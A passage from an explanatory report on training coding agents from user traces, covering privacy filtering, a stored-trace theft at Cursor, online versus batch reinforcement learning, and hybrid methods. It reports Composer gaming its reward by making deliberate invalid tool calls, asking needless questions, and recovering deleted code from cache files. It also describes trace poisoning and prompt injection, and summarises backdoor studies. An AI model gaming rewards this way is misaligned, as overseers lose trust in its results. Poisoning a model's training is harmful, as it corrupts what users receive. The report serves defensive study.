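OpenAI also uses a version of Privacy Filter, a small, publicly released model that masks eight kinds of private information, including names, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch contains the launch date and a project file number. After masking, the email is still readable, but an agent couldn't use it to schedule the launch. The masked version still mentions the "Q2 rollout," which the company might consider confidential.

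Filtering private details out of the records can leave an environment that doesn't make sense or doesn't run. Suppose the shop owner's sales program groups purchases by customer. If a filter replaces every name with the same label, the program will find only one customer, with hundreds of purchases. If the filter masks a password, the program may be unable to open its database.

An environment can also contain far more private information than a conversation. On a standard benchmark, Privacy Filter found about 98% of the private information. If it misses each item independently, the chance that at least one of n items remains is:

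chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that the filter misses at least one private item is 18% for a conversation with 10 such items and 87% for a workspace with 100. These figures are approximate, since a filter that misses an unusual name once may miss it in every file. The filter can also perform much worse on unfamiliar material. In one test on specialized text, its F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms, rose from 54% to 96% after further training. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool."

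Some sensitive information doesn't fit any of the filter's categories. A company's method for setting prices can be a trade secret even if it contains no names. A repository's git history can include the name of everyone who worked on the code, as well as passwords deleted from the current version years ago. A working password is especially dangerous in an environment with internet access, because an agent could use it to log in to the real service.

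### What each privacy method loses

Suppose the shop's sales report crashes because the program can't handle the apostrophe in a customer's surname, O'Brien. A developer who wants to turn this session into an environment could protect the shop's privacy in several ways:

| Method | What happens to the example | What realism it loses | What may still be private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | A label replaces every customer's name | The crash, and the differences between customers | The shop's code, prices and business rules |
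| Substitute synthetic content | "O'Brien" becomes "Miller" in every file | The crash, unless the new name also has an apostrophe | Any code and rules that the developer doesn't replace |
| Keep an abstract description | A model writes a new program in which some names cause a crash | The original code, and much of what made the fault hard to find | A situation so unusual that it identifies the shop |

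Synthetic content usually keeps the program working, but it can remove the irregularity that caused the problem. A developer can check for this by running the same command on the original and altered files. If the command crashes only on the original files, the altered version no longer contains the task. The developer needs to run this check on a machine with restricted access before deleting the original files.

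An abstract description protects privacy best and may be enough to teach a general skill, as the Stanford system's environments with invented customers did. A release test depends more on realism, so a developer may prefer a smaller number of unaltered sessions from people who agreed to their use. None of the projects described so far compared all three methods on the same sessions.

Removing user IDs makes other steps harder, because a developer needs to know which sessions came from the same user to combine them into a fuller workspace, or to keep that user's work from appearing in both training and testing. Replacing each user's ID with a random code solves this, but anyone who obtains the data can then link all of a user's sessions. If one session contains the user's name, the others are no longer anonymous.

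### What happened to Cursor's stored traces

In autumn 2026, an attacker copied stored agent traces from Cursor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, the attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to its training partner, Fireworks, and that Fireworks had exposed. The attacker used the key to copy data from online storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks.

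The stolen traces were mostly from 2025 and came from sessions without Privacy Mode, which Cursor had permission to use for training. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had exposed API credentials, which let software access an online service. The theft didn't include customers' code repositories, or prompts or code from people using Privacy Mode. These percentages are shares of users and customers, so they don't measure how much code was in the traces.

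A small number of traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into software tools that Cursor used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support messages and summaries of some agent conversations. Some of the traces may have come from Cursor's staff, since the credentials gave access to the company's own tools, but Cursor doesn't say so. A company deleting old traces also has to look for other records made from them, such as these summaries.

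Cursor has since ended Fireworks's access to its shared data, expanded its search for stored credentials, and restricted where credentials can be used when it can. The company kept the stolen traces for what it calls "historical offline analysis," so deleting them earlier would have limited the theft without affecting its product. Deleting a trace after building an environment from it also limits what can be stolen, but only if the environment doesn't contain the same secrets.

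### How someone could tamper with the logs

The storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks was read-only, so the attacker could copy the traces but not change them. However, ordinary users can influence logs without a stolen key, because everything they write becomes part of a trace.

An attacker who wants coding agents to recommend a software package they control could open many accounts, ask for ordinary programs, complain about any solution that uses another package, and praise those that use theirs. A system that turns users' complaints into grading rubrics could then create environments that reward agents for choosing the attacker's package.

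Someone without an account could hide instructions in a web page or public repository that agents are likely to read. The instructions would enter the trace as a tool result and could later mislead a model that reads the trace to write tasks or tests. The agent also writes much of the trace, and Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models.

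### How much poisoned data is enough?

Experiments with ordinary text suggest that an attacker may need only a small number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

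An attacker can also tamper with training using only prompts and feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a user asks a model to choose at random between a normal answer and a harmful one, then votes for the harmful one. After training on these votes, the model became more likely to give the harmful answer even without the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to teach models false information and make them write less secure code.

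Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can be harder to poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) had to corrupt about 5% of the human preference data before a hidden trigger reliably survived reinforcement learning. None of these experiments used environments built from agent traces, so it is unknown how much data an attacker would need to corrupt there.

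An attacker who needed 250 environments would have to plant about 26,000 sessions at SWE-Together's yield, or 2,400 at Terminal-Universe's, if planted sessions passed the filters as often as other sessions. An attacker who knows the filters could plant far fewer by writing sessions designed to pass. A single environment can also produce hundreds of rollouts, so fewer than 250 environments might be enough.

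Developers can make tampering harder at several points:

- **Collection:** Limit how many environments can come from one account. With a limit of five, 250 environments would take 50 accounts. Counting only established or paying accounts makes this more expensive.
- **Storage:** Save a digital fingerprint of each trace when it arrives, so that later changes are detectable, and record which environments came from it. If an account turns out to be malicious, the developer can then remove everything built from its sessions.
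- **Construction:** Run the models that read traces on isolated machines without valuable credentials, and have a separate reviewer look for requirements that don't serve the user's goal.
- **Grading:** Check results directly where possible, for example by scanning code for security faults, instead of relying on praise or complaints.
- **Training:** Train a small model with and without a suspicious group of environments and compare the results before the main training run.

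A comparison like this can reveal a general change in behavior, such as a preference for one package. It would probably miss a hidden trigger, because ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the attacker's phrase.

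## How does the batch route compare with online learning in speed and scale?

Cursor can train Composer on a morning's customer sessions and release the updated version the same day. The batch route takes much longer, because a developer has to choose sessions, build environments and train a model in them before any customer benefits. But each same-day update may improve the model only slightly, and a live session normally gives the model just one attempt at a task.

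### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor first used online learning for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, so the company quickly learns whether it was useful. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. At that rate, Tab handled roughly 25 to 33 million requests between updates.

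They explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, then:

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

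The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). However, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

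### Updating Composer every five hours

An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because one request can lead to many edits and the user may take a while to judge them. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor adapted the method to Composer:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts the responses into rewards.
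3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant decline.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward, but part of it comes from the edits Composer makes. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company also looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response.

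Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data stays on-policy or close to it. Suppose users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and an update shortens them. If Cursor kept training on the old complaints, the explanations might become too short. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes such overcorrection more likely.

Even fresh feedback from users is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. Cassano said this makes the method inefficient, because the training computers sit idle for long periods while waiting for new data. In simulated training, Cursor generates rollouts and updates the weights at the same time, and accepts that some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model.

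Cursor tested updated versions of Composer 1.5 on users of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Compared with the earlier version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These results are rare evidence from real customers that online learning can improve an agent, but Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor the number of users, so it is hard to tell how much the first two changes would matter to a user.

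### How Composer gamed the live reward

At first, Cursor discarded any session in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, to avoid a negative reward. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded session would have no effect. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as examples of bad behavior.

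Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but this reward always favored asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Tab's reward creates a similar incentive, because showing nothing scores better than showing a suggestion the programmer will probably reject. This is desirable for Tab because the programmer can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs it fixed, so the agent shouldn't be able to avoid a penalty by leaving the work undone.

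Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This is only partly reassuring, because the company's own monitoring, rather than users, revealed the excessive questions.

Cursor has had to look for gaming in constructed environments too. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cases that Cursor found using agents that monitor training. In one, the model had to rewrite a deleted function, and it recovered part of the definition from a leftover cache file after working out the file's format. In the other, it reconstructed a missing programming interface from compiled Java code.

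### Where the batch route spends its time

A customer's session has to go through five stages before it can affect the next model:

| Stage | What takes time | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Waiting for enough sessions, especially with rare requests | OpenAI's largest sample of chats came from the second and third weeks after a release |
| Selection | Finding failures, removing private data and checking a sample by hand | Stanford's *TRACE* takes about five minutes for one pass over its rollouts |
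| Construction | Rebuilding files, writing graders and running trial attempts | A single trial attempt in Terminal-Universe could take up to four hours |
| Training | Many rounds of rollouts and weight updates | A training step for Composer 2 took 5 to 15 minutes |
| Release checks | Tests, reviews and a gradual release | OpenAI reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release |

These examples come from different projects, so adding them up wouldn't give a realistic total. Environments can be built on thousands of machines at once, so the total build time depends less on how long one environment takes than on how long the slowest ones take. Training steps must run largely in sequence because each depends on the previous one. At the speed in the table, 1,000 steps would take about 3.5 to 10 days.

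Developers can also overlap the stages. Cursor selected and created harder tasks while Composer 2.5 was training, and it could collect sessions for the next model at the same time. This overlap can let developers release models more often, but a session that arrives just after selection still has to wait for the next round.

Agents have made environments faster to build. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build, but it doesn't say how long the agents took.

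### Why 290 updates don't mean 290 times the progress

Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 (Codersera, *Cursor 3 + Composer 2*) and Composer 2.5 on May 19 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*). About 290 five-hour online learning cycles would fit in those 61 days, so online learning could give customers new versions about 290 times as often, though the model would not necessarily improve 290 times as fast.

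The shortest release interval Cursor mentions is five hours, and it doesn't release a version that does badly on the tests. Simulated training also updates the model far more often than the company releases it. If each live cycle makes one adjustment to the weights, as Jackson and colleagues' description suggests, 290 adjustments at five hours each take two months. A simulated run can make as many in one to three days, at 5 to 15 minutes each. The live and simulated adjustments may differ in size, since Cassano said that the live ones are "very large steps," but the comparison shows why release frequency is a poor measure of learning speed.

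The published gains also differ widely. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model it was based on. In its technical report, Cursor attributes this gain to further training on code followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The live updates to Composer 1.5 changed user measures by 2–3%. These figures can't show which method produces more improvement for the same effort, because benchmark scores and user reactions have different scales and live training started from a model that was already good. Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the two methods on the same measure.

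Releasing updates quickly is still valuable. If customers start using a new programming library in March, live training could begin adapting Composer to it that week, while an improvement in Composer 2.5 would reach them in May.

### How many rollouts does one session give?

Speed aside, the two routes extract different amounts of training material from the same traffic. A live session gives one rollout. In the batch route, a recorded session becomes an environment with probability y, the yield, and each environment gives G rollouts:

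average rollouts per recorded session = y × G

The batch route produces more rollouts than live training when the yield times the number of attempts per task (y × G) is greater than 1. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks gave 16 and 128 attempts per task as examples in the interview with Sequoia Capital. With 16 attempts, the developer needs a yield of more than 1/16, or 6.25%. The table applies the formula to the yields from the section on usable environments.

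| Yield | Rollouts per session with G = 16 | Rollouts per session with G = 128 | G needed to match live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97% (SWE-Together) | 0.16 | 1.2 | about 103 |
| 10.4% (Terminal-Universe, all traces) | 1.7 | 13 | about 10 |
| 22.4% (Terminal-Universe, command-line traces) | 3.6 | 29 | about 5 |

Under SWE-Together's strict standard, the batch route needs many attempts per task to produce as much as live training. Under Terminal-Universe's looser standard, it produces more than live training with 16 attempts per task, although a model invented part of each environment.

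Developers can also reuse an environment for later models, whereas a live rollout stops being on-policy once the model has changed. If five models each make 16 attempts, the break-even yield falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. At SWE-Together's yield, each of the five would need about 21 attempts to break even. Reusing an environment for five models is optimistic, because old tasks become too easy as models improve.

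Within one training run, a developer may choose not to reuse tasks. Composer 2 made several attempts at each task, but Cursor never trained it on the same prompt twice. A developer who wants more rollouts without repeating a prompt has to increase the group size or find new tasks.

The number of rollouts also doesn't measure their variety. From 100,000 sessions, live training gets attempts at 100,000 requests, though many will be similar. At a yield of 0.97%, the batch route gets 970 tasks from the same sessions. Attempting each task 103 times produces about as many rollouts, but they cover only about a hundredth as many requests.

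Repeated attempts at the same request are easier to learn from than single live sessions. Suppose Composer succeeds at one request that it usually fails and at another that it almost always completes. In live training, both sessions might earn the same reward. With 16 attempts at each request, the training software can compare each success with its group's average and reinforce the unusual one more strongly.

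Live feedback is missing or unclear in many sessions, as in the Qwen team's study of engineers' replies. If only a quarter of live sessions gave a usable signal, the break-even yield with 16 attempts would fall from 6.25% to about 1.6%. Other signals, such as whether an edit stays in the code, can fill some of the gaps.

Wrong feedback also raises the number of sessions needed. If a fraction e of yes-or-no rewards are wrong at random, the average difference between good and bad behavior shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. To measure it equally well, the developer needs roughly this many times as much data:

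1 / (1 − 2e)²

Training needs about 1.6 times as much data if 10% of rewards are wrong, and more than six times as much if 30% are wrong. The same calculation applies to faulty tests in an environment. Errors that always favor one behavior are worse, because more data makes the model learn the wrong behavior more reliably.

The batch route also has to pay for the computing behind every additional rollout in an environment, whereas live training gets its attempts almost for free from sessions that customers are already running for their own purposes.

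### What each route makes possible

| What the developer needs | Online learning | Batch route |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts from the same start | Usually impossible unless somebody saved the starting state | Possible by design |
| Freedom to try risky actions | A mistake can damage a customer's work | A mistake wastes computing |
| Real users' preferences | Available, but often hard to interpret | Only through records, a simulator or a grader |
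| Practice with rare events | Only when they happen | Available on demand |
| Tasks that last many hours | Feedback arrives late and may concern an older version | Developers can grade the result at once, but attempts still take hours |

Risk limits how far a live model can depart from its usual behavior. Dzhulgakov said live training is effectively a test on customers, so even an experimental version has to be good. Cassano called this the method's paradox, because people won't use a bad model, and without users the company gets no feedback. Live training can therefore only improve a model that already works, so Cursor first teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation.

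Live sessions are better for learning how people work, since they don't depend on a user simulator. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work, which would be trained on their own users' sessions.

Longer tasks weaken the advantage of a five-hour cycle. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an agent works for eight hours before the user sees the result, Cursor may have already replaced the version that started the task. Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again as its agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

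It is also hard to tell which action caused the result in a long task. A training rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the final reward hardly changes if one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of such a mistake. It calculated the model's output probabilities with the hint, then trained the model to give similar probabilities without it, for that turn only. The rest of the rollout still received the ordinary reward.

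Recent models are trained more on long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted toward problems that take many hours. The model scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-hour command-line work, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 also has a larger base model, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer tasks alone.

### How much traffic does a smaller developer need?

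Few companies have as many users as Cursor, and small improvements are hard to detect without them. To compare two versions, a developer can estimate the number of replies needed for each with a common rule of thumb:

replies per version ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the rate of dissatisfied replies and d is the change the developer wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% of replies are dissatisfied, as in the Qwen team's data, and an update reduces this by a relative 3.13%, to about 19.4%, the developer needs about 65,000 replies for each version. A service with 1,000 replies a day would take more than four months to collect both sets, so it couldn't verify an update like Cursor's every five hours.

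*CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that collects live rollouts from any agent using a standard chat interface and stores them in a replay buffer, so that the training software can draw on earlier rollouts. This can help a model learn more from each session when traffic is limited, but the older the rollouts are, the less they reflect the current model.

In the batch route, a small developer can run many attempts at a few carefully rebuilt tasks and add public or invented tasks. The developer still needs enough sessions to learn what customers ask for, and enough computing power for the rollouts. A small company with little of either may do better to buy a model and improve its instructions.

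### Release reviews and isolation

Updating a model every few hours leaves little time for safety checks. Cursor's tests can reveal a sudden loss of coding ability, but a small decline might be mistaken for random variation. If each of 290 updates lowered a score by a tenth of a point, the total loss would be 29 points. A developer can guard against this by comparing each version with both its predecessor and a fixed older version. The short cycle also gives the company less time to spot coordinated feedback from malicious accounts.

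OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a much slower process for the company's most capable models. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also trains these models without live internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its strongest models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

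Rules like these are hard to follow with online learning. The company can isolate the computers that update the weights, but the rollouts happen in a product that may be connected to customers' files, accounts and the internet. Reviewing every version for several days would also make a five-hour cycle impossible. The batch route fits the rules more easily, because rebuilt environments can run without outside connections and the developer has one finished model to review. For a less capable model with narrow tools, frequent updates may be an acceptable risk.

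### The case for live experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human-written data can't take agents far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on those effects. For example, an assistant could learn to give better recipes from a person's report of whether a cake tasted good.

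An environment checks only the consequences its builder thought to include, so a model can master it and still fail in situations that nobody anticipated. Live use also keeps changing as people adopt new tools and delegate harder work.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that the company training a model usually can't access the computers on which customers use it, and that writing a reliable reward for every new situation is impractical. Its system instead draws lessons from the agent's live sessions and trains the model to retain them. The improved model then collects better sessions for the next round. This avoids having to recreate a customer's machine, but the model can learn only from what happened in the sessions.

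But Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't require an update every five hours. An agent also learns from the effects of its actions when it practices in an environment, which developers can base on real sessions. The argument is strongest for consequences that are hard to simulate, such as whether a user still finds the work useful a month later.

### The case for built environments

Training environments let developers choose what the model practices. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To create some of them, Cursor gave an agent a real project with many tests and had it delete a feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model in training then had to write the feature again, and the original tests checked the result. With online learning, Cursor would have had to wait for a customer to need that feature and guess from the customer's reply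 whether the code worked.

For Grok 4.5, Cursor designed many problems to be so hard that even leading models failed at them. Live sessions would contain few such problems. In an environment, the model can also fail many times before its first success, which a real customer would not tolerate.

Cursor has good reason to promote live training because its many users give it an advantage there. Yet its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 emphasize harder problems and better environments and don't mention live updates. Dzhulgakov described live training as "the cherry on top" of a model that has already learned most of its skills, though Cassano hoped it would one day contribute more.

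### Systems that combine the two

A developer can use both routes, because the same session can provide a live reward now and an environment later. Cursor already trains Composer in simulation before updating it live. Other researchers connect the two routes more closely by saving the starting state of a live task and retrying it after the user has left.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, call their method Self-Rewarded Exploration, or SRE. It works as follows:

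1. The software saves a copy of the workspace before the agent starts.
2. The agent completes the task once and gets one piece of feedback, consisting of a score and a comment.
3. When the computers are free, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the workspace, without seeing the feedback.
4. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric from the task, the live attempt and the feedback.
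5. The frozen model scores each new attempt three times with this rubric, and the software takes the median.
6. The software uses the seven scores to update the agent by a method similar to GRPO.

The score from the live attempt isn't part of the group. The frozen model tends to give higher scores than the user, so mixing the two would make the live attempt look worse than it was.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, then gave the trained agent 200 new tasks of each kind. The agent used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model. In the table, the gain is the average difference in live-task scores from an agent that never learns. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

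| Method | Research: live gain | Research: new tasks | Office: live gain | Office: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| Retrieving earlier successes (CASCADE) | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on the live attempt alone (REINFORCE++) | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Training on seven further attempts (SRE) | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Training on live attempts alone helped a lot with research tasks but not with the live office tasks. The extra attempts improved all four results, although on new office tasks SRE beat retrieving earlier successes by only 1.2 points. REINFORCE++ still trailed SRE on research tasks when given twice as many updates to match SRE's training compute. The agent's general abilities stayed about the same.

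The model's own scores are often wrong, so more attempts don't automatically help. Tan and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scored of K attempts gives a better result on average than making a single attempt if:

average quality of the best of K attempts − average quality of one attempt > 2ε

Here ε is the largest error in the scores, after subtracting any error common to the whole group. If one attempt has an average quality of 0.40 and the best of seven has 0.65, the difference is 0.25, so the method can tolerate errors of up to 0.125. In the experiments, performance rose as the number of attempts increased from three to five to seven. A separate analysis suggested that the benefit levels off at about seven or eight attempts.

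Saving the workspace in advance also changes the break-even calculation, because the developer doesn't have to rebuild anything. If every copy works, the yield is 100% and each session gives seven extra rollouts. But the developer needs permission and space to store the copies, and they still leave out anything on other companies' computers.

The users in this experiment were language models with hidden rubrics, and they gave feedback after every task. Real users are less consistent. When Tan and colleagues removed half the feedback or made much of it misleading, the agent still did better than it had without training, but that test covered only 20 training steps. The result supports retrying saved tasks, but it doesn't show how well the method works with real users.

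*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) also uses idle periods, but starts from a mistake in the recorded attempt. The system repairs the faulty step, has the agent continue from there, and trains on both the original attempts and the continuations. It also reconstructs complete solutions and verifies them before using them as examples. The method depends on finding the right step to repair, and Shen and colleagues found that leading models rarely find it. MetaClaw, another system for personal agents, also trains while the user is inactive. In addition to updating the model's weights, it builds a library of reusable skills.
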